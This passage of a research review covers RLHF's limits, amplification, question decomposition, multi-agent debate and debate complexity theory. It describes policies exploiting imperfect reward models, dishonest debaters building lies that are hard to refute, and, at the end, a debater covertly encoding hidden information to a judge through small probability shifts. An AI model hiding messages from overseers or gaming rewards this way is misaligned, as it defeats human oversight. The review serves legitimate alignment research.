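The fullest critique is the 2023 paper *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Stephen Casper, Xander Davies and 30 co-authors, mostly at universities. It sorts the problems by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. It also separates problems that better technique could fix from "fundamental" ones, which RLHF cannot fully solve or which require a method other than RLHF. The fundamental problems include people's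 inability to evaluate hard tasks well and a policy's tendency to exploit an imperfect reward model.

OpenAI's own experiments support both charges. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models, each optimized harder than the last against the same reward model. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more, people liked the summaries less while the predicted scores kept rising, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Leike and colleagues had already called this sort of loophole possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling and reprinted an example from Atari.

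Sometimes the human judges caused the problem. In the 2019 experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% of the time on news articles, though the model was mostly copying whole sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers had checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. The reward model learned the labelers' preferences, which didn't match what the researchers wanted.

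One reply is that the method works well where people can tell good behaviour from bad, which covers much of what users ask for. For harder tasks, the agenda proposed the recursive scheme, which hardly anyone adopted. In their critique of the widely adopted method, Casper and co-authors listed AI-assisted feedback among the possible remedies, and named recursive reward modeling and debate as research agendas of this kind. The mention is brief and doesn't assess whether recursion would work. It is also not entirely an outside view, since David Krueger co-authored both the critique and the 2018 agenda.

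*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, objects to using human preferences as the target for alignment. The four argue that preferences represent human values poorly, partly because some values may be impossible to weigh against each other on a single scale. They would have AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and have the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards.

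In the 2017 method, when a person said that two clips could not be compared, the program left that answer out of the data, and the reward model still gave both clips a number. If some values really are incommensurable, the procedure discards evidence of this.

Leike and colleagues deliberately limited the reward modeling paper to one agent and one user, leaving out the questions of whose preferences to follow and how to combine them. But they wrote that reward modeling was neutral between ethical outlooks as long as users supplied enough feedback. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors would dispute that, because fitting a single scale of reward to people's choices depends on an assumption about what values are like.

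The agenda does contain a partial reply. Leike and colleagues pointed out that for any set of acceptable behaviours, some reward function gives reward only when the agent stays within that set. A reward function can therefore encode a standard of conduct without representing anyone's preferences. This shows that such a function exists, but not that a model would learn it from comparisons made by real people.

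The question came up in practice with InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues wrote instructions for their contractors and, in the final evaluations, told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The comparisons therefore recorded judgments against a standard as well as personal taste, which is closer to what Zhi-Xuan and co-authors recommend than the word "preferences" suggests. But the researchers set the standard without negotiation. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that no system could match everyone's preferences at once.

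### Leike's forecast

A little over a year after the agenda appeared, Jan Leike, who then led DeepMind's alignment team, predicted that reward modeling would become "a lot more popular". In the Future of Life Institute podcast *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he said its popularity had already grown over the previous two years. He argued that people were starting to realise they couldn't use reinforcement learning in the real world without reward modeling, and thought this was most obvious to robotics researchers.

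Leike's prediction was right. By 2023, Burns and colleagues described RLHF as a core part of training assistants such as ChatGPT. Leike's reasoning was less accurate. The two Berkeley papers fit it, since both came from reinforcement learning research with an interest in robots, but the method became popular through language models. In the same interview, he had said that DeepMind focused on agents that act in the world, while OpenAI and Ought, a research nonprofit, were interested in answering questions and fine-tuning language models.

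Commercial results explain the spread of training on human feedback better than the reward modeling paper's agenda does. InstructGPT showed that the method could make a small model more useful to customers than one over 100 times its size, for a small fraction of the larger model's training cost. A company with no interest in alignment would have wanted that. Other researchers were reaching the method by other routes. Ziegler and colleagues described concurrent work by Florian Böhm and co-authors, who learned a reward function for summaries from human ratings and then used reinforcement learning to optimise for it.

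The paper proposed both reward modeling and a recursive version of it, but only reward modeling spread. If the paper's arguments had driven adoption, the recursive version should have spread somewhat too. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that reward modeling spread because it had working experiments behind it from 2017 and, later, a successful product.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the paper, because recursive reward modeling was much harder to try. Leike said in the interview that it was still "only in the idea stage". A good test needed a task too hard for people to judge directly but easy enough for the systems of 2019 to learn, and few tasks met both conditions. He considered chess, with helper agents colouring the threatened squares so that a novice could recognise checkmate. But machines could already play chess, so the result wouldn't have impressed anyone, and he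 thought easier experiments could answer the same questions about errors in the training signal.

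## Similar methods in language-model research: question decomposition and multi-agent debate

Large language models made the more ambitious proposals of 2018 much easier to try. By 2022, anyone with access to a good model could have it split a hard question into easier ones, or have several copies of it argue, just by writing instructions in English. Many researchers did so. Their methods closely resemble amplification and debate, but only some of their papers cite the 2018 work, and most of the researchers had different goals.

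### One question, split three ways

"What profession do H. L. Mencken and Albert Camus have in common?" is hard for a system that looks for an answer in one place, because the facts are in different articles. Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, used this example to introduce a system with three parts:

- A decomposition model turns the question into two simpler ones, "What profession does H. L. Mencken have?" and "Who was Albert Camus?"
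- An existing question-answering model answers each of them and returns the sentence in which it found the answer.
- A recomposition model reads the original question along with the sub-questions and those sentences, and gives the final answer.

The team, based at Facebook AI Research and universities in New York and London, had no examples of well-split questions to learn from. They gathered about 10 million simple questions, mostly from the web, and matched each hard question q with a pair of simple ones, s₁ and s₂, that scored highest on

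similarity(q, s₁) + similarity(q, s₂) − similarity(s₁, s₂)

The last term stops the program from picking the same sub-question twice. These rough matches were then used to train the decomposition model.

Perez and colleagues tested the system on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require information from two Wikipedia paragraphs, and scored answers by their word overlap with the correct answer. Splitting questions into sub-questions raised the score from 77.0 to 80.1, and from 65.2 to 76.2 on a version with deliberately misleading paragraphs. Providing the sub-questions without their answers didn't help.

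Perez and colleagues cited the amplification paper only briefly, in one sentence of their introduction, for the general strategy of using the ability to answer simple questions to answer harder ones. But the acknowledgements suggest closer contact, since the team thanked Christiano for feedback and Perez held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research.

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used no additional training. They put a few worked examples in the prompt and had the model list the easier questions inside a hard one, then answer them in order. For the Mencken question, the model would first identify Mencken's profession, then identify Camus's with the first answer included in the prompt, and finally answer the original question. Each answer can build on the ones before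 it, whereas Perez and colleagues' sub-questions are independent.

The Google team got its clearest results on artificial tasks. The model succeeded 74.0% of the time at joining the last letters of twelve words, compared with 31.8% for chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning in a single pass. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose only from 60.9% to 62.4%. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost all the problems it had failed if a person broke them down correctly, and they remarked that someone who knows how to break down a problem has in effect solved it.

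*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) separated the work further. A "decomposer" writes one sub-question at a time and sends it to a handler, which may be another prompt, a search engine or an ordinary program. For the Mencken question, one handler could look up each man's professions and another could compare the lists. If a sub-question is still too hard, its handler can split it again. To reverse a long list, for example, the decomposer halves it, reverses each half by the same procedure and joins the results in the opposite order. This recursion makes the method the closest of the three to amplification, which also splits questions into ever smaller ones.

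Both prompting papers cite Perez and colleagues, but neither cites the amplification paper. Khot and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, traced their approach to modular neural networks from 2016 and to their own earlier work. Zhou and colleagues took the term "least-to-most" from educational psychology.

### What amplification does with the combined answer

All these systems stop at the combined answer, whereas amplification trains the model on it and then uses the improved model to help with the next questions. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) added a second model, H′, which learns to split questions and combine answers as the person would. H′ and the main model then generate the training data together, which saves the person's time.

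No step needs an answer key, because what counts as a good answer depends on how the person chooses to combine the pieces. After training, the model can answer without splitting the question, and its method may be quite unlike a person's.

Answering the Mencken question, by contrast, doesn't change a prompted model. Perez and colleagues did train their recomposition model on HotpotQA's correct answers, but they didn't feed its output back into another round. In its 2018 announcement, OpenAI had already contrasted amplification with several algorithms that split up problems at test time.

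The prompting results still raise a difficulty for amplification, which needs people who can split tasks they can't do. Zhou and colleagues' remark implies that such people are rare, at least in mathematics. Christiano and colleagues expected splitting tasks to be easier than solving them. In their tests, H′ needed tens of thousands of examples, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a program supplied the splits, and they acknowledged that the tests didn't show whether people could split interesting real-world tasks.

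### Models that learn from their own reasoning

Other researchers did train models repeatedly on their own output. The best-known early example for language models is the Self-Taught Reasoner (*STaR*), developed by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues at Stanford and Google (2022). The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for thousands of questions. A program keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the researchers train the original model on it and use the improved model for the next round. When the model gets a question wrong, the researchers give it the correct answer as a hint, and it tries to generate reasoning that leads to that answer.

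With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 72.5% on a test of everyday knowledge, compared with 60.0% after ordinary training on the answers alone. A model 30 times larger scored 73.0%.

Like amplification, STaR repeatedly uses a slow process to teach a fast one. This approach comes from Expert Iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber applied to the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). Zelikman and colleagues named Expert Iteration as an inspiration but did not cite the amplification paper.

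The omission is reasonable because STaR, unlike amplification, has an external objective. An answer key determines what the model learns from, and Zelikman and colleagues showed that their loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. STaR therefore keeps the external objective used in Expert Iteration, which amplification was meant to replace.

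Checking answers against a key also lets some bad reasoning through. On questions with five options, a random guess is right a fifth of the time, and STaR keeps the reasoning that came with it, even if that reasoning is bad. Zelikman and colleagues suggested replacing the key with the majority answer from many attempts, so that STaR could learn from questions alone. That would bring it closer to amplification, though there would still be no person whose judgment defines a good answer.

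*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) extends STaR's loop from single chains of reasoning to strategies for finding them. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main iterative baseline, but objects that selecting only for correct answers leaves models poor at detecting their own errors.

### Ought's invitation and OpenAI's book summaries

Safety researchers tried to interest others in amplification. In June 2019 Ought, the nonprofit that Leike had mentioned, was looking for collaborators on three machine learning projects that it was not working on itself. One would test whether learning to split up high-school maths problems worked better than ordinary supervised learning. Another would train networks on the internal steps of conventional computer programs. The third would vary the amount of computation with the difficulty of the question, to see whether this made amplification more robust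 and efficient.

The proposal received little visible response. A forum post that shared it drew no comments, and Perez, Zhou, Khot, Zelikman and their co-authors did not cite it, even though three of the four teams later worked on maths problems. Some researchers may have replied privately, but these papers show no sign that the invitation led to academic work on amplification.

The fullest continuation came from OpenAI. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) chose book summarisation, which is slow to check because a person has to read a whole novel before judging a summary of it. A program cut each book into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised them. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, repeating this until one remained. At each level, people wrote sample summaries or compared two of the model's, and the researchers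 trained the model on these judgments with RLHF.

Someone judging a higher-level summary read only the summaries directly beneath it. Wu and colleagues estimated that judgments on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much each. But a person who sees only the lower summaries can't catch a mistake in them.

For the final test, pairs of labelers read 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, as human summaries sometimes did, but on average the model did much worse than people. Its summaries often read like lists of events. When the model was given only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for a woman's hand for a dance, it reported a marriage proposal.

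Training at the upper levels helped less than the team had hoped. A model trained only on the opening part of each book's tree did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. Juric and colleagues had asked in their 2020 survey whether errors would stay within bounds in such a scheme. Here, errors from the lower levels built up on the way to the final summary.

Wu and colleagues cited all three 2018 papers. They called their method an instance of amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task, and also a form of recursive reward modeling, since the lower summaries help people evaluate the higher ones. They left out amplification's last step, training a single model to do the whole task directly, because that model would have needed to take in an entire book at once.

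Wu and colleagues made substantive use of ideas from the 2018 papers, and Christiano and Leike managed their team. They also noted the resemblance to academic work, describing Perez and colleagues as using similar ideas with a single step of decomposition.

### Several copies, one answer

Multi-agent debate began to spread in May 2023, when two teams posted papers on it. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), from MIT and Google, illustrated the procedure with the problem of counting the gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies.

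1. Copies of the same model answer separately. One copy muddles the algebra and says 225. Another finds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a correct total of 595.
2. A program shows each copy the other's solution and asks for an updated answer. The first copy corrects the rubies, miscounts the emeralds and says 560. The second copy keeps its answer.
3. The program repeats the exchange. The first copy now accepts 595, and the copies agree.

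Most of the experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and two rounds. Accuracy rose from 67.0% for one copy to 81.8% on arithmetic, from 77.0% to 85.0% on GSM8K, and from 63.9% to 71.1% on multiple-choice exam questions. In some cases the copies reached the right answer even though all of them had started with a wrong one, but in others they settled on a wrong answer and confidently confirmed it. Du and colleagues found the models rather "agreeable", perhaps as a result of RLHF, and got better results from prompts that made them more stubborn.

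"Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate" (2023) was inspired by Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*. It cites the 2018 debate paper as the most similar earlier work and explains that, unlike in its own method, Irving and colleagues had humans assess the debates. Stating this difference makes it a little more than a passing citation, though the 2023 paper used nothing from the proposal.

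Du and colleagues also suggested training the original model on the answers the debates produced. A single copy would then learn to match a group of copies, which is close to amplification with no person involved, though Du and colleagues didn't cite the amplification paper. Others have pursued the idea, and *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) cites a training procedure for "internalized multi-agent debate".

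The other paper came from Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese company Tencent. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) wanted to stop models from sticking to a wrong answer when asked to reflect on it. One debater defends an answer, another has instructions to disagree, and a third model acts as judge, ending the debate once it finds the solution clear. In their example, the question is how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another with three times its radius. The tempting answer is three, but the opposing debater points out that going round the larger circle adds a turn, and the judge accepts four.

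Liang and colleagues' method has a judge and two opposed sides, so it looks more like the 2018 scheme by Irving and colleagues than Du and colleagues' method does. Liang and colleagues did not cite the 2018 paper, even in a later revision that cited Du and colleagues as concurrent work and named AI feedback for alignment as a future direction.

Liang and colleagues also tested a weaker judge on translating ambiguous Chinese sentences into English. With GPT-3.5 in every role, human raters gave the translations an average of 3.69 out of 5. When Vicuna-13B, a smaller model, judged the same debaters, the score fell to 3.47. GPT-3.5 without debate averaged 3.42 on the same sentences, so most of the benefit of debate disappeared with the weaker judge. Liang and colleagues drew a different lesson, that strong debaters with a weak judge do better than weak debaters with a strong judge, which scored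 3.25.

### Better answers or better supervision

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 to help a judge who knows less than the debaters. Du and colleagues used equally capable copies of a language model, which could revise their answers during the debate, and measured success by whether the final answer matched an answer key. The 2018 proposal was meant for supervisors who don't have such a key.

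Good results for multi-agent debate are therefore weak evidence for debate as supervision. If three copies of a model can correct each other's arithmetic, it doesn't follow that a person could judge a debate between two systems about something only they understand. Failures are also weak evidence against it, because copies that adopt each other's answers too readily are not playing the competitive game that Irving and colleagues proposed. Separate experiments have tested whether debate helps a weaker judge.

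The difference can be lost as citations pass from paper to paper. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025), which is about recommending things users don't expect, credits Irving and colleagues with "a debate procedure to verify the accuracy and safety of powerful AI agents", the same words Du and colleagues had used. It omits their next sentence, about human judges, and lists the 2018 proposal among methods that improve reasoning through communication between models. This suggests that the description could have been written without reading the debate paper.

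Research on multi-agent debate has also had some contact with research on debate as oversight. For example, *CortexDebate* (2025), a paper on improving multi-agent debate, cites the study "Debate helps supervise unreliable experts".

### Does the exchange beat a vote?

The simplest way to combine answers from several copies of a model is to take the most common one, a method called self-consistency or majority voting. Multi-agent debate takes more compute because each copy has to read the others' answers and write again, so it is only worth using if it does better than a vote.

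Du and colleagues' comparison of debate with voting gave mixed results. On arithmetic, debate scored 81.8% and voting 69.0%, a large gap. On GSM8K, debate scored 85.0% and voting 81.0%, but on only 100 problems. The standard errors were 3.5 and 3.9 points. If the two samples are treated as independent, the four-point difference has a standard error of about √(3.5² + 3.9²) = 5.2 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The debating copies also wrote at least two answers each, so debate used more of the model's output than voting did.

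Liang and colleagues reported 37.0% accuracy with debate and 29.5% with voting on 200 trick questions, a difference of 15 questions. GPT-4 answered 51.0% correctly on its own.

Later comparisons were less favourable. *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning* (2024) reported that one model with a good prompt did about as well as the best discussion methods. *If Multi-Agent Debate Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (2025) tested several versions of debate and found that they often did no better than voting, even when they used more computation, although mixing different models helped. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that models sometimes abandoned correct answers to agree with their peers, which is consistent with Du and colleagues' remark about agreeableness.

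*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) takes up all three of these critiques. By then the subject was large enough to have its own survey, *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025). In October 2026, *Beyond Answer Sharing* proposed another form of debate, in which agents engage with particular peers. Mainstream researchers have thus given multi-agent debate the kind of repeated, sceptical testing that the 2018 authors might have wanted for their own proposal, but to answer a different question.

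### What a missing citation can prove

The papers treat the 2018 proposals they most resemble in quite different ways.

| Paper | Closest 2018 proposal | Treatment | Main source credited for the approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Amplification | Cited in passing | Earlier systems for splitting questions |
| Zhou and colleagues | Amplification | Absent | Chain-of-thought prompting; educational psychology for the name |
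| Khot and colleagues | Amplification | Absent | Modular neural networks |
| Zelikman and colleagues | Amplification | Absent | Expert Iteration |
| Wu and colleagues | Amplification and recursive reward modeling | Cited, used and distinguished | The 2018 papers |
| Du and colleagues | Debate | Cited and distinguished | *The Society of Mind* |
| Liang and colleagues | Debate | Absent | Research on self-reflection and simulated agents |

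A missing citation shows that the researchers felt no need to credit the proposal and that reviewers accepted the omission. It also means that readers can learn least-to-most prompting thoroughly without finding out that amplification exists.

A missing citation doesn't show that the researchers had never heard of the idea. Zhou and colleagues and Khot and colleagues both cited Perez and colleagues, who cited Christiano and colleagues, so that work could have influenced them indirectly. Liang and colleagues cited a paper that describes the debate proposal. Researchers also tend to cite the results they have to beat in an experiment, and the 2018 papers reported none for language models.

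The methods themselves are better evidence of whether later papers borrowed from the 2018 proposals. Splitting problems into parts is much older than 2018. Wu and colleagues traced it in machine learning to work from 1992 and 1993, and Perez and colleagues mentioned question-answering programs from the 1970s. The newer element in amplification was training on combined answers without an answer key, and in debate it was training models to argue before a judge who knows less than they do. The papers that don't cite the proposals contain neither element, apart from Liang and colleagues' brief test of a weaker judge, which involved no training. Parallel work is therefore a likelier explanation than unacknowledged borrowing, and it fits Christiano's remark that training of this kind might arise without anyone reading the proposals.

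## How theorists developed the debate proposal

Unlike most language-model researchers, complexity theorists worked on the debate proposal itself. Its main theorem is that debate with optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE. The theorem sets no limit on the debaters' computing power, so an honest debater may need exponentially many steps to win.

Irving and colleagues built the debate proposal on existing mathematics. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of unlimited provers persuading a polynomial-time verifier to a 1981 paper on alternating Turing machines, and Irving and colleagues proved their theorem in a few lines from a textbook result. Their new step was to interpret the verifier as a human supervisor and the provers as trained AI systems.

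This gave theorists a precise claim, but one that relied on assumptions no real debater meets. Irving and colleagues had pointed out some of the gaps. They didn't know whether nearly optimal play would be nearly honest. They also had no natural protocol for processes that involve chance, because a dishonest debater could choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the outcome is very unlikely.

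### When the truth wins

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík and Carey wrote that researchers had mostly neglected the theory of debate. Neither had co-written the 2018 debate paper, but both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, part of the safety community. Kovařík was also at the Czech Technical University.

In their model, the world is a list of features, and the answer to the question is a number that depends on some of them. Two debaters who know all the features each give an answer, then take turns revealing N features each. The judge updates on this evidence by Bayes' rule, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief does better. If the true answer depends on at most N features, it wins, because an honest debater can reveal them all without help. If it depends on N + 1, the judge can end up as wrong as possible.

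Kovařík and Carey called a question unfair if one side needs a longer argument than the other. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all four of its bolts are tight. All four are tight, but each debater has only three turns. The honest debater shows the judge one tight bolt per turn, while the opponent talks about something irrelevant. A judge who started out thinking each bolt was equally likely to be tight or loose now thinks there is a 50% chance that the bridge is safe.

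Other debates are unstable. If the question is whether the number of tight bolts is even, this judge can't answer after seeing three bolts, because the fourth can still reverse the answer. A debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix, making the opponent waste a turn explaining the fix. Kovařík and Carey suggested reversing the order of speakers as a check. If that changes the debaters' rewards a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

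These results damage the 2018 proposal less than they seem to, because the debaters here can only reveal individual facts, whereas Irving and colleagues let debaters make broad claims for an opponent to attack. For example, the honest debater could say that all four bolts are tight, and the opponent would have to name a loose one for the judge to check. Kovařík and Carey thought such claims were probably critical to debate's success, but left them for later work.

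### A flaw that neither debater can find

Broad claims have their own problem, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, one of the 2018 authors, named the obfuscated-arguments problem. They described it in a December 2020 post on the AI Alignment Forum. Several theory papers and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) have since cited the post.

The standard example is a number x that is the product of two enormous primes. Alice falsely claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that each one contains no factor of x. Both debaters can quickly test whether x is prime, so both know that at least one of these claims is false. But Bob would have to factor x to find out which, and nobody has published an efficient way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer. He has to guess an interval, Alice divides it into smaller ones, and he guesses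 again. The judge will probably end up checking a number that isn't a factor, and Alice will win.

In the 2018 example of counting primes, Bob could always identify which half of the range Alice had miscounted, but only because he had unlimited computing power. When debaters have realistic limits on computing power, a lie can be easy to construct and practically impossible to refute. This contradicts the central claim of the 2018 paper, at least for some questions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that this problem arose without prompting in earlier practical trials of debate.

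### Writing out every step

The 2023 doubly-efficient protocol avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole computation. Bob then points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues combined this protocol with cross-examination, in which a participant questions separate copies of a debater that can't coordinate their answers. Barnes and Christiano had introduced cross-examination in another forum post in February 2020.

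The protocol also allows for people who disagree or change their minds. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn and tells Alice to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws.

1. Alice considers a study and estimates a 75% probability that a human rater would call it flawed.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's, say 0.5 and 0.8. They add the numbers and drop the whole part, which leaves 0.3. Since this is below 0.75, Alice records the study as flawed and leaves it out. Neither debater can rig the result as long as the other's number is random, which deals with the worry about chance in the 2018 paper.
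3. If Bob thinks 75% is wrong, he stops the debate and human raters judge the study. Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

The number of ratings the protocol needs depends on how sensitive the final answer is to people's judgments. If shifting every rating probability by at most ε can change the probability of the final answer by at most Kε, that number is proportional to K². When K stays fixed, a longer computation needs no more ratings. But with the published constants and K = 1, settling a single challenge takes about 20 million ratings, which is too many for anyone to run the protocol.

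The 2023 protocol also loses much of what made debate attractive. In the 2018 version, the debaters could settle a question whose full explanation would be exponentially long, but now Alice has to produce a complete argument that a sufficiently patient person could check from beginning to end.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) returns to debaters with unlimited computing power and examines how little the judge needs to read. Irving and Brown-Cohen wrote it with colleagues at Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Haifa and Rutgers University. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million gates. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate, and the other, Bob, names a faulty one. The judge reads that gate's name, its output and its two inputs.

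The paper also gives theorists a reason to study debate that is unrelated to safety. Proving that a debate judge must read at least log₂(n) + 6 bits to decide some efficiently solvable problem with n input bits would also prove that the problem needs a circuit of at least 8n gates. The best known lower bound for any explicit problem of this kind is about 5n, and improving it is a central problem in complexity theory.

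### Estimating instead of answering

Prover–estimator debate, the 2025 answer to obfuscation, again lets Alice break her claim into parts. Bob now gives each part a probability of being true, rather than having to find the false one, and Alice picks a part where she thinks his estimate is too high or too low.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Alice has to guess which part to pick and will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she splits that part the same way, his next estimate is off by at most 0.01. Alice's reward depends on the size of the error she finds in Bob's estimates, so hiding a flaw from both debaters earns her very little.

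Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. The computing power he needs is comparable to hers except for a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts she splits a claim into at a time. This factor is 64 for two parts but over a billion for ten, so the guarantee is useful only when q is small.

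Bob can also use low probabilities to defeat a true argument. To win, an honest Alice needs an argument that survives small errors in its parts. The paper calls an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each part has at most an ε probability of being wrong. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 do, one error is enough and ρ is 50. The protocol rejects true claims that have no stable argument, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail.

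The main theorem in the first version of the safety team's paper was wrong because of a faulty definition of stability. Lijie Chen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin found and corrected the error, and they are now co-authors.

Chen, Li and Xun then improved on the protocol with Brown-Cohen. In their version, Bob wins at once if he shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks one part of the argument at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. Nobody who wrote the 2018 papers co-wrote this one, although Irving had co-written the 2023 protocol, prover–estimator debate and the study of the judge's reading, and Christiano had co-written the 2020 posts.

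In the example with two thirds of the studies in favour, if Alice lies about the majority, at least a quarter of the studies she cites are false, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false one. If each study's claim rests on a similar vote, his chance of following the lie through both levels is at least 1 in 16. He can repeat the debate until he is almost sure to catch the lie. With 99 studies at each level, a full check would cover 9,801 items. Honesty is now each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does, whereas the 2025 guarantee held only on average.

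Li and colleagues also proved that, for arguments with sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box needs on the order of ρᵈ queries. Such a protocol can use people's answers but has no information about how they reach them. Li and colleagues concluded that debate theory can't go much further without dropping the black-box assumption, which all the earlier protocols shared.

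### Why not a single prover?

Other theorists started from interactive proofs, which date from 1985. In an interactive proof, a weak but trusted verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. The theory has its own results about weak supervisors and doesn't require two debaters.

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), Anil, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, trained neural networks as both prover and verifier. The verifier tries to give the right answer, while the prover argues for one fixed answer whether it is right or not. In one test, the verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a blue plus sign but could examine only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there and check.

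The researchers then stopped training the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. Every "yes" from the verifier was still correct. When tested the same way, a verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover gave no correct "yes" answers. The order of play also mattered, because if the prover has to settle on its strategy first, its best option is to send messages that reveal nothing.

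Anil and colleagues discussed the 2018 debate paper in one paragraph on related work. They said they were more interested in discovering good rules of proof than in relying on competition between debaters, and that Barnes and Christiano's forum post was closer to this aim. Their paper would have been much the same without the debate proposal.

Hammond and Adam-Day, both in Oxford's computer science department, put debate and prover–verifier games into one framework in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024). They compared the protocols by the hardest class of problems each can settle in theory. One such class is NEXP, the problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

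| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Problems it can settle |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Prover–verifier game (2021) | 1 | One message | NP |
| Debate (2018) | 2 | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof (2024) | 1 | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| The same with a second prover (2024) | 2 | Many rounds | NEXP |

Debate is one option in Hammond and Adam-Day's work, and a single prover does equally well. But their verifier learns from examples with known correct answers, and debate was supposed to work without those.

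Theorists have a better reason to want a second debater when a computation relies on human judgment. The proof that one prover can reach PSPACE requires an exact mathematical description of the computation, so it fails when some steps consist of asking a person. The 2018 debate theorem still holds in that case, a property theorists describe by saying that the result "relativizes".

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) at MIT objected that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, proper incentives for both, and one that tells the truth. They wanted single-prover proofs that relativize, meaning that the proofs still work when the computation consults a black box, such as human judgment. Earlier work had shown that no single-prover method can handle every computation of this kind, so they looked for special cases. One is a computation whose result stays the same if a small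 fraction of the human answers are wrong, so the verifier can check just a sample of them.

Chen and colleagues used the tools of interactive proofs but took their question from the debate papers, so they made substantive use of the 2018 proposal even though they aimed to replace it. Their condition is also close to those used by researchers who were trying to repair the proposal. It is a special case of the stability that Li and colleagues require, and the 2023 protocol's K is a similar measure. Schemes with one prover and schemes with two both seem to need arguments that don't depend on every human judgment being right.

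### Hidden aims, learning and mistaken judges

Some of the criticism from 2026 concerns what the theorems leave out. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, argued that a debater can win with a correct answer and still pursue another goal through what it chooses to tell the judge. They studied the 2023 protocol, in which Alice's probabilities only have to be approximately right. She can shift each one slightly to convey information unrelated to the question, and the total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues proposed checking for errors that persist over several rounds, which limits this particular strategy.

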